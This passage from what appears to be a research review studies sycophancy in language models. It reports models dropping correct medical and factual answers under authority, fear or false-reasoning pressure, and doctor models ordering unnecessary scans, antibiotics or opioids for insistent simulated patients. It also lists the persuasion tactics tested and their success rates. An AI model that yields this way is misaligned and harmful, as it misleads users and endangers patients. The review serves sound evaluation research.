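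The margin account suggests why a model that resists one claim may still give in over a long conversation. Suppose a model has a margin of 4 and each message pushes it 1.5 towards the wrong answer. A single-claim test would show no change, but the third message would flip the answer. If each push were instead half as strong as the one before, the total would never exceed 3, and the answer would stay the same however many messages followed.

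Xu and colleagues found signs of both patterns in Llama-2-7B. When the model kept its answer, its confidence was generally lower after one persuasive message. After four, its confidence had fallen further on some questions and risen on others, perhaps because arguing for its answer had strengthened the model's position. Measuring the margin after every message, on the same questions and with neutral messages as a control, would show which pattern current models follow.

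## Medical questions under persuasion

Tests of medical robustness cover at least three tasks. In exam tests, a model answers a medical question correctly and must then keep its answer under pressure. In consultation tests, the model must reach the right diagnosis while interviewing a patient who favours a wrong one. In treatment tests, the model must decline when a patient asks for a drug or scan that guidelines advise against.

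Exam questions and diagnoses have correct answers. With treatment requests, a model can correctly identify a scan as unnecessary and still order it, so declining the scan is closer to refusing a harmful request than to sticking to a correct answer.

### Physicians who rule out the right answer

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models exam questions and told them that other physicians had rejected the correct answer, in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*. Five models were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three were open models with eight billion parameters. The questions were the 1,273 in MedQA's test set, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and a harder set from Medbullets, an online teaching resource.

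The researchers varied how firmly the other physicians rejected the right answer (they had either ruled it out or only thought that it might be wrong), whether those physicians were experts or novices, and whether the prompt described the model as a medical expert or a medical assistant. Firmness mattered most. The proprietary models were more accurate without the physicians' false opinion but lost more accuracy when the prompt stated it firmly. GPT-4o was the easiest to mislead, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was easier to mislead than the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash.

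Lim and colleagues suggest that proprietary models have had more training on human preferences and so align more closely with users' opinions. A simpler explanation is possible, because each prompt included an instruction to choose the correct answer "accordingly", which a model could reasonably read as an instruction to accept the physicians' view. Models that follow instructions better would then score worse. Counting losses in percentage points also penalises more accurate models, because they have more right answers to lose.

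Some open models improved after reading the false opinion, apparently through confusion. For example, one question was which drug was not a likely cause of a patient's symptoms. The right answer was bromocriptine, but the prompt said that expert physicians had ruled it out. Llama 3 chose it anyway, then wrote that the physicians had ruled it out as a cause and that it needed to find another option. The prompt also names the right option, which may make a weak model more likely to choose it regardless of the physicians' stated opinion. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by having the other physician favour a wrong answer.

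The paper is also inconsistent about its main finding. The main text lists "ruled out" as the firm wording, while the supplement lists it as the tentative wording. The supplement is probably wrong, but if the analysis used the supplement's labels, tentative language did more damage than firm language.

### Three rounds of clinical pressure

Med-Stress applies pressure only after the model has answered. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, tested nine models on 800 questions, with 200 each from MedQA, two medical parts of MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers sent it three more messages, all using one of four kinds of pressure:

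- repeated doubt, in which the user asks the model to check its answer
- authority, in which a senior doctor supports a different answer
- false reasoning, in which the user offers a plausible but incorrect physiological argument
- fear of harm, in which the user presents a wrong answer as the safer choice

In the paper's example, a young woman has signs of polycystic ovary syndrome, and the right next step is to test her glucose and cholesterol. The false argument is that her weight contradicts this answer, and the appeal to fear is about missing a fatal condition. The pressure grows over the three messages, but they contain no new clinical evidence, so the model should always keep its answer.

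The table gives each model's starting accuracy and the share of its correct answers that it kept through all three messages, averaged over the four kinds of pressure. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that the model answered correctly both at the start and after the third message.

| Model | Right before pressure | Of these, kept | Right at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 41.5% | 41% |
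| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.6% | 62.7% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0% | 86.2% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 92.2% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.4% | 65.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B | 93.0% | 58.3% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 80.4% | 66% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 78.8% | 7.2% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3% | 1.6% | 1% |

GPT-4o started with the most correct answers but kept fewer than half of them. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, finished with more correct answers than GPT-4o despite starting with fewer. The six models that started with at least 93% correct kept between 42% and 92% of their correct answers, so a high exam score is a poor predictor of whether a model will keep its answers under persuasion.

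Knowledge and stability may still be related, since the two least stable models also had the lowest starting accuracy. But the rank correlation between the two columns across all nine models is 0.4, which is too weak to establish a relationship with so few models. The starting scores of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are also inflated, because Xiao and colleagues kept only questions that all three had answered correctly in an earlier round.

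Xiao and colleagues summarise their results with a "knowledge-robustness gap", which is a model's starting accuracy minus the share of its right answers that it keeps under persuasion. The gap is 56 points for GPT-4o and less than 2 for Qwen3-4B. But a model that started with 20% of answers right and kept 20% of those would have no gap, so the share kept is a better guide to stability.

GPT-4o's average also combines very different results for different kinds of pressure. After three messages, it had abandoned 16% of its right answers under repeated doubt, 58% under fear of harm, 63% under false reasoning and 96% under authority. Judging by the published scores, its flip rate under authority averaged about 45% over the first two messages, so much of the increase came with the third. Because the messages became more forceful, this could reflect either accumulated pressure or a stronger final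 message.

DeepSeek-R1 kept far more of its answers under persuasion than DeepSeek-V3.2 did, and Xiao and colleagues credit R1's written reasoning. But HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for complex medical reasoning, kept only 7% of its answers, so neither medical training nor reasoning is enough to make a model stable.

### A patient who favours the wrong diagnosis

In a consultation, a model has to get the relevant facts from a patient who may already have settled on an explanation, whereas an exam question provides them all at once. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned the 1,273 MedQA questions into three-round conversations. GPT-4o mini played the patient, and the tested model could not see the original case. After the conversation, the tested model chose from the four exam options.

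Each patient came in two versions. The ordinary patient described the case fully and neutrally. The biased patient believed a plausible wrong answer, emphasised the symptoms that fitted it and played down the others without omitting any.

The researchers also gave the finished transcripts to o1-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, and asked it for a diagnosis. The table shows how often each diagnosis was correct.

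| Model that interviewed the patient | Its own diagnosis, ordinary patient | Its own diagnosis, biased patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, ordinary patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
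| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

All six models did worse with the biased patient, losing between 7 and 39 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, but 81% of its errors matched the patient's preferred answer. It therefore agreed with the patient in about 61% of all cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 16%.

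Each question has three wrong options, so Zuo and colleagues compare the share of errors that match the patient's belief against a baseline of one in three. This baseline is too low because they chose the belief for its plausibility, and models would probably pick it in more than a third of their errors even with a neutral patient.

A biased patient can impair both a model's diagnosis and its interview. When GPT-3.5 Turbo interviewed the biased patient, o1-mini could still diagnose 64% of the cases from the transcripts, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had most of the information but failed to use it. But o1-mini also scored 5.5 to 14.8 points lower on every model's transcripts when the patient was biased. When it conducted the interviews itself, it lost only 2.1 points (from 87.2% to 85.1%). The interviews may suffer because the model asks fewer useful questions or states its agreement with the patient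 in the transcript.

Zuo and colleagues recommend using one model for conversation and another for diagnosis. They report that this recovered 139% of the accuracy that Gemini 1.5 Pro lost to bias. The figure exceeds 100% because o1-mini is more resistant to bias and also diagnoses more accurately when the patient is neutral. For GPT-4o, the arrangement slightly lowered accuracy with biased patients. Instructions to watch for bias or consider all the medical aspects gave small and inconsistent gains.

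Models' resistance in this test did not predict their resistance in the test by Lim and colleagues, which used the same MedQA questions and some of the same models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was easier to mislead than Gemini 1.5 Flash when physicians had rejected the right answer, but it lost far less accuracy when a patient favoured a wrong one. GPT-4o was the most susceptible model in one study and among the most resistant in the other. Stronger models may defer to physicians but not to patients, or the instruction to choose "accordingly" may have caused the difference.

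### Requests for care that guidelines advise against

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, simulated emergency consultations in which a patient demands unnecessary care. They tested 19 models as the doctor, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the patient. Each conversation lasted ten exchanges, and the patient had instructions never to accept a refusal. The three requests were:

| Patient's condition | Request | Acquiescence |
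|---|---|---|
| Migraine-type headache for two days, no warning signs | CT scan | 44.0% |
| Facial pain and congestion for eight days, no fever | Antibiotics | 37.9% |
| Back pain for three days after lifting, no warning signs | Opioids | 27.2% |

Acquiescence means that the doctor model agreed to order or prescribe what the patient wanted. Three models, including the one that had played the patient, judged each transcript, and at least two had to find that the doctor had agreed. Agreement after eight refusals counted the same as immediate agreement, and conditional agreement also counted. Two physicians reviewed 95 of the conversations and almost always reached the same verdict as the judges.

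The measure corresponds to an attack success rate rather than a flip rate. Peng and colleagues did not test a patient who asks once and accepts the answer, so some of the doctors might have agreed without any persuasion. The doctor's instructions included the relevant guideline, but they asked it to "consider" such guidelines and described patient satisfaction as important. Some agreement may therefore reflect how a model balanced those instructions.

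The models varied widely in how often they agreed. Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed in all 75 of its conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick each agreed in 88% of theirs. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 mini agreed in 47% of its conversations, and the older GPT-4.1 nano in 9%.

The choice of persuasion tactic made much less difference. The five tactics were expressing fear, citing the experience of friends or other doctors, challenging the doctor's judgement, treating the decision as already made and citing supposed research. Acquiescence ranged from 35.1% when the patient treated the decision as made to 39.3% when the patient cited research. None of the ten pairwise differences was statistically significant, although the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.

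Peng and colleagues conclude that models vulnerable to one tactic are generally vulnerable to all. Similar averages across tactics do not establish this, because some models could be vulnerable to fear and others to citations. Whichever tactic they used, the patients also had the same instructions to keep asking and to escalate, so persistence may have caused most of the effect in every condition.

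The effect of fear also varied by request, which the averages don't show. Fear was the least effective tactic for obtaining opioids (22.1%) but the most effective for obtaining a CT scan (50.5%). A patient's fear of a brain tumour gives the doctor a reason to order a scan, but fear is less of a reason to prescribe opioids. Each rate comes from only 95 conversations, so the contrast needs confirmation.

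GPT-5's compliance varied widely with the request. It never prescribed opioids or antibiotics, but it agreed to the scan in 13 of 25 conversations. Peng and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to immediate and vivid harms, such as addiction, than to the delayed and diffuse harms of unnecessary scans. Safety training could also contribute, since people often seek opioids for misuse, which gives developers a reason to train models to refuse such requests. GPT-5 mini did not fit this pattern, as it agreed to prescribe opioids most often.

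A transcript from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supports treating this task as a kind of refusal task. The model first cited the evidence-based guideline correctly, but by the third exchange it ordered the CT scan anyway. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which models comply with illogical requests for medical misinformation even though they can identify the information as wrong.

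The comparison with harmful requests has limits. A doctor may reasonably depart from a guideline for an individual patient, and an unnecessary scan is much less harmful than instructions for a weapon. A model should also change its decision if the patient reports something new that warrants it.

### When a diagnosis should change

Suppose a patient has had congestion and facial pain for eight days, without a fever, and asks for antibiotics. The guideline in *SycoEval-EM* reserves antibiotics for bacterial sinusitis, diagnosed when symptoms last at least ten days, are severe, or worsen after initially improving. The patient meets none of these criteria, so the model should decline the request and explain that a virus is the likely cause.

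The patient replies that their last doctor always prescribed antibiotics. This is evidence of that doctor's habits, not of what is causing the present illness, so the diagnosis should stay the same. The patient then says they are a nurse and feel sure the infection is bacterial. A nurse may have noticed something relevant, so the model should ask what they noticed, since a specific finding would be useful evidence and their confidence alone adds little.

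In the next message, the patient says that they were recovering on day five but have become much worse since yesterday. This is new evidence because it matches one of the guideline's criteria. Suppose the model had put the probability of a bacterial infection at 10%, and that 60% of patients with a bacterial infection report this pattern, compared with 10% of those with a virus. The report then raises the odds of a bacterial infection sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 40%. A virus is still more likely under these assumptions, but the illness now meets the guideline's criterion and antibiotics are a reasonable option.

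The patient has wanted antibiotics from the start and may have invented the relapse. If 20% of patients without a relapse would claim one to get the prescription, the claim would be about 2.4 times as likely with a bacterial infection as with a virus, and it would raise the probability of a bacterial infection to only 21%. Before deciding, the model should ask when the symptoms improved and which ones returned, or recommend an examination.

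Persistent symptoms are also evidence, so if the patient returns on day 11 with no improvement, the model should revise its diagnosis even if the patient offers no argument. A sensible doctor might have said on day eight that antibiotics would be an option if the symptoms lasted until day 11. This advice would follow the guideline, but *SycoEval-EM* could count it as acquiescence because it is a conditional agreement.

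A model that gave in to the nurse's claim would prescribe antibiotics before hearing about the relapse. A model that waited for the evidence would end up with the same prescription, so a test has to record when the answer changed and what the patient had said by then.

### Is medicine special?

Models might flip more often on medical questions partly because doctors, nurses and patients routinely defer to specialists, and text about medicine reflects this. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, measured how far a specialist's opinion moves recent models. They gave ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 200 dental radiology cases in Turkish, half of them with images, and asked for a diagnosis without listing options.

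On average, the models diagnosed 58.8% of the cases correctly without a hint. Accuracy fell to 35.5% when the prompt said that a radiologist had found the case consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. It fell less when the prompt presented the same diagnosis without mentioning a specialist. Gemini 3 had the highest initial accuracy, 65.0%, but it fell by half. Images made no overall difference.

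Geduk and colleagues call this sycophancy, but some deference was justified. They chose wrong diagnoses that shared features with the right ones, so a radiologist could truthfully say that a case was consistent with the wrong one. A specialist is also likely to be more reliable than a model that gets four in ten cases wrong, so a model that accepts the report as genuine may be right to switch its answer.

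The models' stated confidence averaged 90% without a hint and 77% after the radiologist's opinion, far above their accuracy in both cases. After seeing the opinion, they were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a clinician could not have used the confidence scores to spot errors.

Authority does not always have this effect. Geduk and colleagues cite an evaluation of 20 models by Omar and colleagues, in which only two of ten fallacies, one of them an appeal to authority, made models more likely to accept fabricated medical content. They also cite an unreviewed study of five frontier models, which were more sycophantic toward vulnerable users, such as a medical student, than toward authority figures. The overall sycophancy rate in that study was only 7.1%. By contrast, SycEval, which tests models on mathematics and medical advice, classed 58% of responses as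 sycophantic, though only 15% involved a change from right to wrong.

Models also defer to experts outside medicine. In PARROT, GPT-4 followed a false expert claim less often on professional medicine questions than on global facts questions.

The other explanation is that models are less sure of medical answers, so the same pressure changes more of them. Lim and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since false opinions did more damage on the harder Medbullets questions. Huang and colleagues also discarded a larger share of medical research questions than of general factual questions when they kept only those that GPT-4o answered confidently.

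In Med-Stress, GPT-4o answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly when Xiao and colleagues asked them again, so few of its right answers can have been guesses. It still abandoned 96% of them under a senior doctor's authority, compared with 16% under repeated doubt. Uncertainty is therefore a poor explanation for these results. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the type of pressure. Xiao and colleagues did not apply this authority test outside medicine, so it is unknown whether a senior historian would sway the model as much on a historical fact.

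Lack of knowledge explains even less well why models agree to patients' requests for unnecessary care, because Peng and colleagues included the relevant guideline in the instructions to the model acting as the doctor. Better medical knowledge could make a model more confident in its exam answers and diagnoses, but it would not necessarily stop the model from ordering a scan it had just called unnecessary.

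## The same models tested in several domains

Researchers can isolate the effect of the domain by testing the same models with the same procedure and changing only the kind of question. Huang and colleagues did this with general facts, medical research and hate speech, and Tan and colleagues with professional knowledge and safety.

### Six models on facts, medicine and hate speech

Huang and colleagues tested six models on 420 questions from BoolQ, 368 from PubMedQA and 448 from Latent Hatred, all with yes/no answers. When a model answered correctly, they sent it up to four misleading messages, beginning with a bare claim. They counted a flip if the model gave a wrong answer at any later check.

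The table shows each model's robustness in this baseline condition, averaged over the four appeals. The bracketed figures for Qwen 2.5-72B come from the paper's appendix.

| Model | BoolQ (facts) | PubMedQA (medicine) | Latent Hatred (social bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% (71.5%) | 17.2% (28.2%) | 19.6% (21.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
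| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Mean | 43.5% | 18.0% | 37.7% |

The formula in the paper's appendix counts only the questions that the model answered correctly at first. Robustness is then 100% minus the flip rate, and GPT-4o-mini's losses of 16% on BoolQ and 57% on PubMedQA are flip rates. The main text instead defines robustness with all questions in the denominator, which cannot be right for these figures. Llama 3.2-3B could then score 1.5% on PubMedQA only if it had answered at least 98.5% of the questions correctly before persuasion, which is implausible for a model with three billion parameters.

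Other figures in the appendix support this reading. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test and asked for confidence scores, Llama 3.2-3B answered correctly at the start of 2,704 conversations and kept its answer in 231 of them, or 8.5%. Its reported robustness in that test ranges from 4.5% to 19.1% across domains. Dividing the flips by all 4,944 conversations (1,236 questions with four appeals each) would have given about 50%.

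The main table seems to use the wrong denominator for Qwen 2.5-72B alone. The model's figures there are about 0.85, 0.61 and 0.93 times those in the appendix, and these ratios barely change across the baseline and the six modified conditions. This would happen if the main table gave the share of all questions that the model still answered correctly, and the model had initially answered 85%, 61% and 93% of them correctly. The appendix figures are therefore comparable with those for the other models. Using them raises the three means slightly, to 45.3%, 19.8% and 38.0%.

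All six models were less robust on medical questions than on general facts. On hate speech, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-7B were about as robust as they were on general facts, Mistral was far more robust, and the two largest models were far less robust.

The correction also narrows the gap between the two Qwen models from 17 points to nine. Huang and colleagues report average robustness of 49.3% for the 7B model and 32.5% for the 72B model, but the appendix figures put the 72B model's average at 40.2%. They suggest that more extensive alignment training may make larger models more agreeable. The remaining gap comes entirely from hate speech, where the 72B model was 40 points less robust. It was 14 points more robust on facts and about equal on medicine, so the result is weak evidence that larger models are more agreeable in general.

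### How the six strategies changed the results

Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with each of their six modifications to the source, message or receiver. Presenting the source as a supervisor affected each model similarly across all three domains. It lowered the robustness of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B and both Qwen models, although some of GPT-4o-mini's changes were too small to distinguish from chance. It raised Mistral's robustness by 17 to 30 points in each domain and left Llama 3.2-3B's almost unchanged.

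Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem also had a similar effect in each domain, lowering its robustness by 20 points on facts, 18 on medicine and 20 on hate speech. These results suggest that a model's response to a particular social cue can carry over between domains, even when its overall robustness does not.

The polite rewording had less consistent effects. It made all six models more robust on hate speech but made GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B less robust on facts and medicine. GPT-4o wrote the polite versions, and it may have weakened the arguments about hateful posts as well as softening their tone.

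Combining strategies did not always make an attack stronger. Huang and colleagues applied the most effective source, message and receiver strategies together to five of the models. GPT-4o-mini's robustness on hate speech fell to 42%, but Mistral's rose to 90%, twice its baseline. Under the combined attack, Mistral was the most robust of the five on both medicine and hate speech, so the ranking of models depends on the attack.

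### Nine models on knowledge and safety

In their DuET-PD test, Tan and colleagues asked nine models 650 questions from MMLU-Pro and 472 from SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions. The flip rates below are for answers given after three misleading messages, averaged over the seven kinds of appeal.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: right at first | MMLU-Pro: flip rate | SALAD-Bench: right at first | SALAD-Bench: flip rate |
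|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 67.8% | 54.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 24.2% | 73.3% | 54.7% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31.5% | 83.1% | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5% | 85.8% | 74.6% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7% | 89.7% | 69.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.5% | 95.2% | 75.4% | 80.6% |
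| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% |
| Mean | 38.85% | 79.31% | 70.36% | 52.15% |

All nine models lost a smaller share of their correct answers on safety questions than on knowledge questions. But SALAD-Bench, as used here, tests safety judgements rather than compliance with harmful requests. For example, a question about hiding money in a bank account under a false identity has two options that describe ways to do it and one that recommends seeing a financial adviser.

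GPT-4o chose an unsafe option in 15% of the SALAD-Bench safety questions before any persuasion. Leading models comply with a much smaller share of plainly stated harmful requests, so a model may answer these questions partly as it would an exam. The flip rate on SALAD-Bench is therefore a poor estimate of an attack success rate.

Tan and colleagues also compared repetition (asserting a wrong option without support) with more elaborate appeals. The table shows flip rates for the two OpenAI models and the seven open models, pooled over both domains.

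| Message | OpenAI models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion only (repetition) | 32.2% | 76.0% |
| With evidence | 40.9% | 74.0% |
| With logic | 40.3% | 73.4% |
| With authority endorsement | 40.2% | 76.0% |
| With expert endorsement | 38.3% | 74.6% |
| With negative emotion | 34.7% | 65.9% |
| With positive emotion | 34.1% | 65.8% |

Evidence, logic and endorsements made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini flip more often than a bare assertion did. For the open models, a bare assertion worked at least as well as any appeal, and emotional appeals made some of their answers less likely to flip. The figures pool knowledge and safety results, so they don't show whether elaborate appeals work better on one than the other.

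Huang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because their first message was also a claim with no supporting argument. In the version with confidence scores, 82.5% of Llama 3.2-3B's flips came after that first message, compared with 19.4% of GPT-4o-mini's. So in all three domains, most of Llama 3.2-3B's flips came before it had seen any argument.

### Do the same models resist in each domain?

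Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the order of models carries over from one domain to another. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n · (n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The ranks below follow from the baseline robustness scores, with 1 for the most robust model. They are the same with either set of figures for Qwen 2.5-72B.

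| Model | BoolQ | PubMedQA | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Only the two Qwen models swap ranks between BoolQ and PubMedQA, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Among the nine models in DuET-PD, Gemma-2-9B moves three places between knowledge and safety, Qwen2-7B moves two, and GPT-4o-mini and both Mistral models each move one. The squared differences add up to 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/720 = 0.87.

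| Domains compared | Models | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ and PubMedQA | 6 | 2 | 0.94 |
| PubMedQA and Latent Hatred | 6 | 6 | 0.83 |
| BoolQ and Latent Hatred | 6 | 10 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro and SALAD-Bench | 9 | 16 | 0.87 |

The models rank in largely the same order on factual and medical questions, but their level of robustness differs. GPT-4o-mini ranked first on both, yet its flip rate was more than three times as high on medical questions. A developer could use a factual test to guess which of several models is the most stable on medical questions, but not to decide whether that model is stable enough to use.

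Even the ranking of the models is uncertain, because so few were tested. If two rankings of six models were unrelated, their correlation would still be 0.71 or more about 7% of the time. On PubMedQA, the two Qwen models are only 0.6 points apart in the appendix figures. If they swapped places there, the correlation between facts and medicine would rise to 1, and the correlation between medicine and hate speech would fall from 0.83 to 0.71. The paper's confidence intervals are usually only two or three points either side, but they reflect the choice of questions, not the choice of models.

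The correlations for the six models also depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which ranks first in every domain, and Llama 3.2-3B, which ranks last in every domain. Across the other four models, the correlation is 0.80 between facts and medicine, 0.40 between medicine and hate speech, and exactly zero between facts and hate speech.

DuET-PD also includes two models each from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and models from the same family may share training data and methods. Averaging the flip rates within each family leaves five cases, the four families and Gemma, and lowers the correlation between knowledge and safety from 0.87 to 0.70. With only five cases, unrelated rankings would reach 0.70 about 12% of the time. All the models in both studies date from 2023 or 2024, so rankings might carry over from one domain to another better or worse among current models.

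Comparisons within model families are better evidence of a link between domains. In DuET-PD, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B each changed their answers under persuasion more often than their predecessors did, on both knowledge and safety questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that more extensive preference training could have made the newer models more agreeable.

### Capability or readiness to yield

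General capability could produce these correlations without any specific link between the domains. A more capable model may have more factual knowledge, make better safety judgements and follow a long conversation more accurately, which would help it keep its answers in every domain.

Initial accuracy on MMLU-Pro gives a rough way to check this. Among the nine models, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.483 with resistance on MMLU-Pro and 0.717 with resistance on SALAD-Bench. A partial correlation estimates how strongly the two kinds of resistance are related after allowing for accuracy:

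(0.867 − 0.483 × 0.717) / √[(1 − 0.483²) · (1 − 0.717²)] = 0.85

The correlation barely falls, so differences in accuracy explain little of it. However, nine models are too few to rule out capability as an explanation, and one exam measures only part of a model's capability. Size alone also explains little. Llama 3.3-70B has ten times as many parameters as Qwen 2.5-7B but was less robust in all three domains.

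The results fit a general readiness to accept whatever the user asserts better than they fit a shared skill at judging arguments. In Tan and colleagues' results, the models' ranking by receptiveness was even more similar between knowledge and safety than their ranking by flip rate, with a correlation of 0.93. Within MMLU-Pro, models that lost more of their right answers also tended to correct more of their wrong ones (a correlation of 0.88). If the shared factor were skill at judging arguments, the models that best resisted misleading messages should have been at least as good as the others at accepting corrections. But GPT-4o, which had the lowest flip rate on knowledge, corrected 85% of its errors, while Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest flip rate, corrected 99%.

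### Models that break the pattern

Under persuasion, Llama 3.3-70B kept 45% of its correct answers on factual questions but only 7% on hate speech, while Mistral 7B kept 9% on factual questions and 46% on hate speech. A factual test alone would make Llama look like the better choice for a moderation system, although users could persuade it to abandon nearly all its correct verdicts on hate speech.

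Gemma-2-9B is the clearest exception in DuET-PD. It lost 86% of its right answers on knowledge, more than either Mistral model, but only 27% on safety, almost as few as GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, lost more than 94% in both domains.

Some exceptions may come from the test rather than the domain. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 appear in both studies. Both tests use factual questions, but Mistral lost a larger share of its right answers than Qwen on BoolQ (91% vs. 42%) and a smaller share on MMLU-Pro (83% vs. 90%).

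Mistral's result on BoolQ is also inconsistent with a later experiment in the same paper. Huang and colleagues retested the untrained model on about 40 BoolQ questions, chosen from those on which it had flipped before. Its robustness was 58.6%, compared with 8.9% in the main test, even though the selection should have made the questions harder. The main test ran the model through a commercial service and the later experiment may have used the researchers' own server, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference. A score of 58.6% in the main test would have moved Mistral from fifth place to third.

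### Asking for a confidence score

People who state how sure they are of an opinion can become more resistant to persuasion. Huang and colleagues tested whether this also holds for models by repeating the experiment and asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. The table shows robustness without and with that request in the baseline condition. It uses the appendix figures for Qwen 2.5-72B.

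| Model | BoolQ | PubMedQA | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% → 82.9% | 42.9% → 43.3% | 88.2% → 62.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 71.5% → 57.9% | 28.2% → 15.8% | 21.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% → 52.9% | 28.8% → 25.1% | 61.1% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% → 28.8% | 12.7% → 11.2% | 7.2% → 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% → 45.2% | 4.7% → 28.1% | 45.5% → 45.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 4.5% | 4.7% → 19.1% |

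The request lowered robustness, averaged over all strategies, in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. It often made persuasion more effective, but it helped Mistral on facts and medicine and Llama 3.2-3B on hate speech. In the baseline condition, the average over the six models stayed about the same on facts and medicine but fell from 38.0% to 24.7% on hate speech.

The effect could also depend on the strategy. On factual questions, the request alone barely affected GPT-4o-mini, but the same request from a supervisor cut the model's robustness from 82.5% to 40.2%.

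Huang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence may expose hidden uncertainty, that the scores may be only weakly connected to what keeps an answer stable, or that producing a score may interfere with keeping the answer. Exposed uncertainty or interference would explain a fall in robustness, but not the fivefold rise in Mistral's robustness on BoolQ. Asking for a confidence score also changes the format of the reply, and small format changes can alter a model's answers for reasons unrelated to confidence.

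Asking for confidence scores also lowered the rank correlations between domains, from 0.94 to 0.77 for facts and medicine, from 0.83 to 0.49 for medicine and hate speech, and from 0.71 to 0.26 for facts and hate speech. Qwen 2.5-7B, for example, dropped from second place to last on hate speech. Since asking for one extra number changed the rankings this much, they may depend a good deal on the exact prompt.

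### Why the levels differ between domains

#### Initial confidence

Models may flip more often in some domains because they are less sure of their answers there. Results by subject within MMLU-Pro support this. Models initially answered 61% of biology questions correctly and flipped on 55% of those. In physics, they initially answered 23% correctly and flipped on 75% of those. Across all 13 subjects, higher initial accuracy goes with a lower flip rate, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The subject averages don't match the means for the nine models and may include other versions, so they are only a rough guide.

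Accuracy explains other gaps much less well. Llama-3.1-8B was right about twice as often on safety as on knowledge, but its flip rate was almost the same in both domains. Qwen 2.5-72B apparently got 93% of its initial hate-speech verdicts right, more than in either of the other domains, yet it was least robust on hate speech.

For four of the six models, the answers they kept despite persuasion had higher average initial confidence than those they changed after the first message. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 4.56 and 4.20 out of 5. Qwen 2.5-7B showed the reverse, with an average of 2.85 for the answers it kept and 4.01 for those it changed. These averages pool all three domains, so the differences may partly reflect which domains the kept answers came from.

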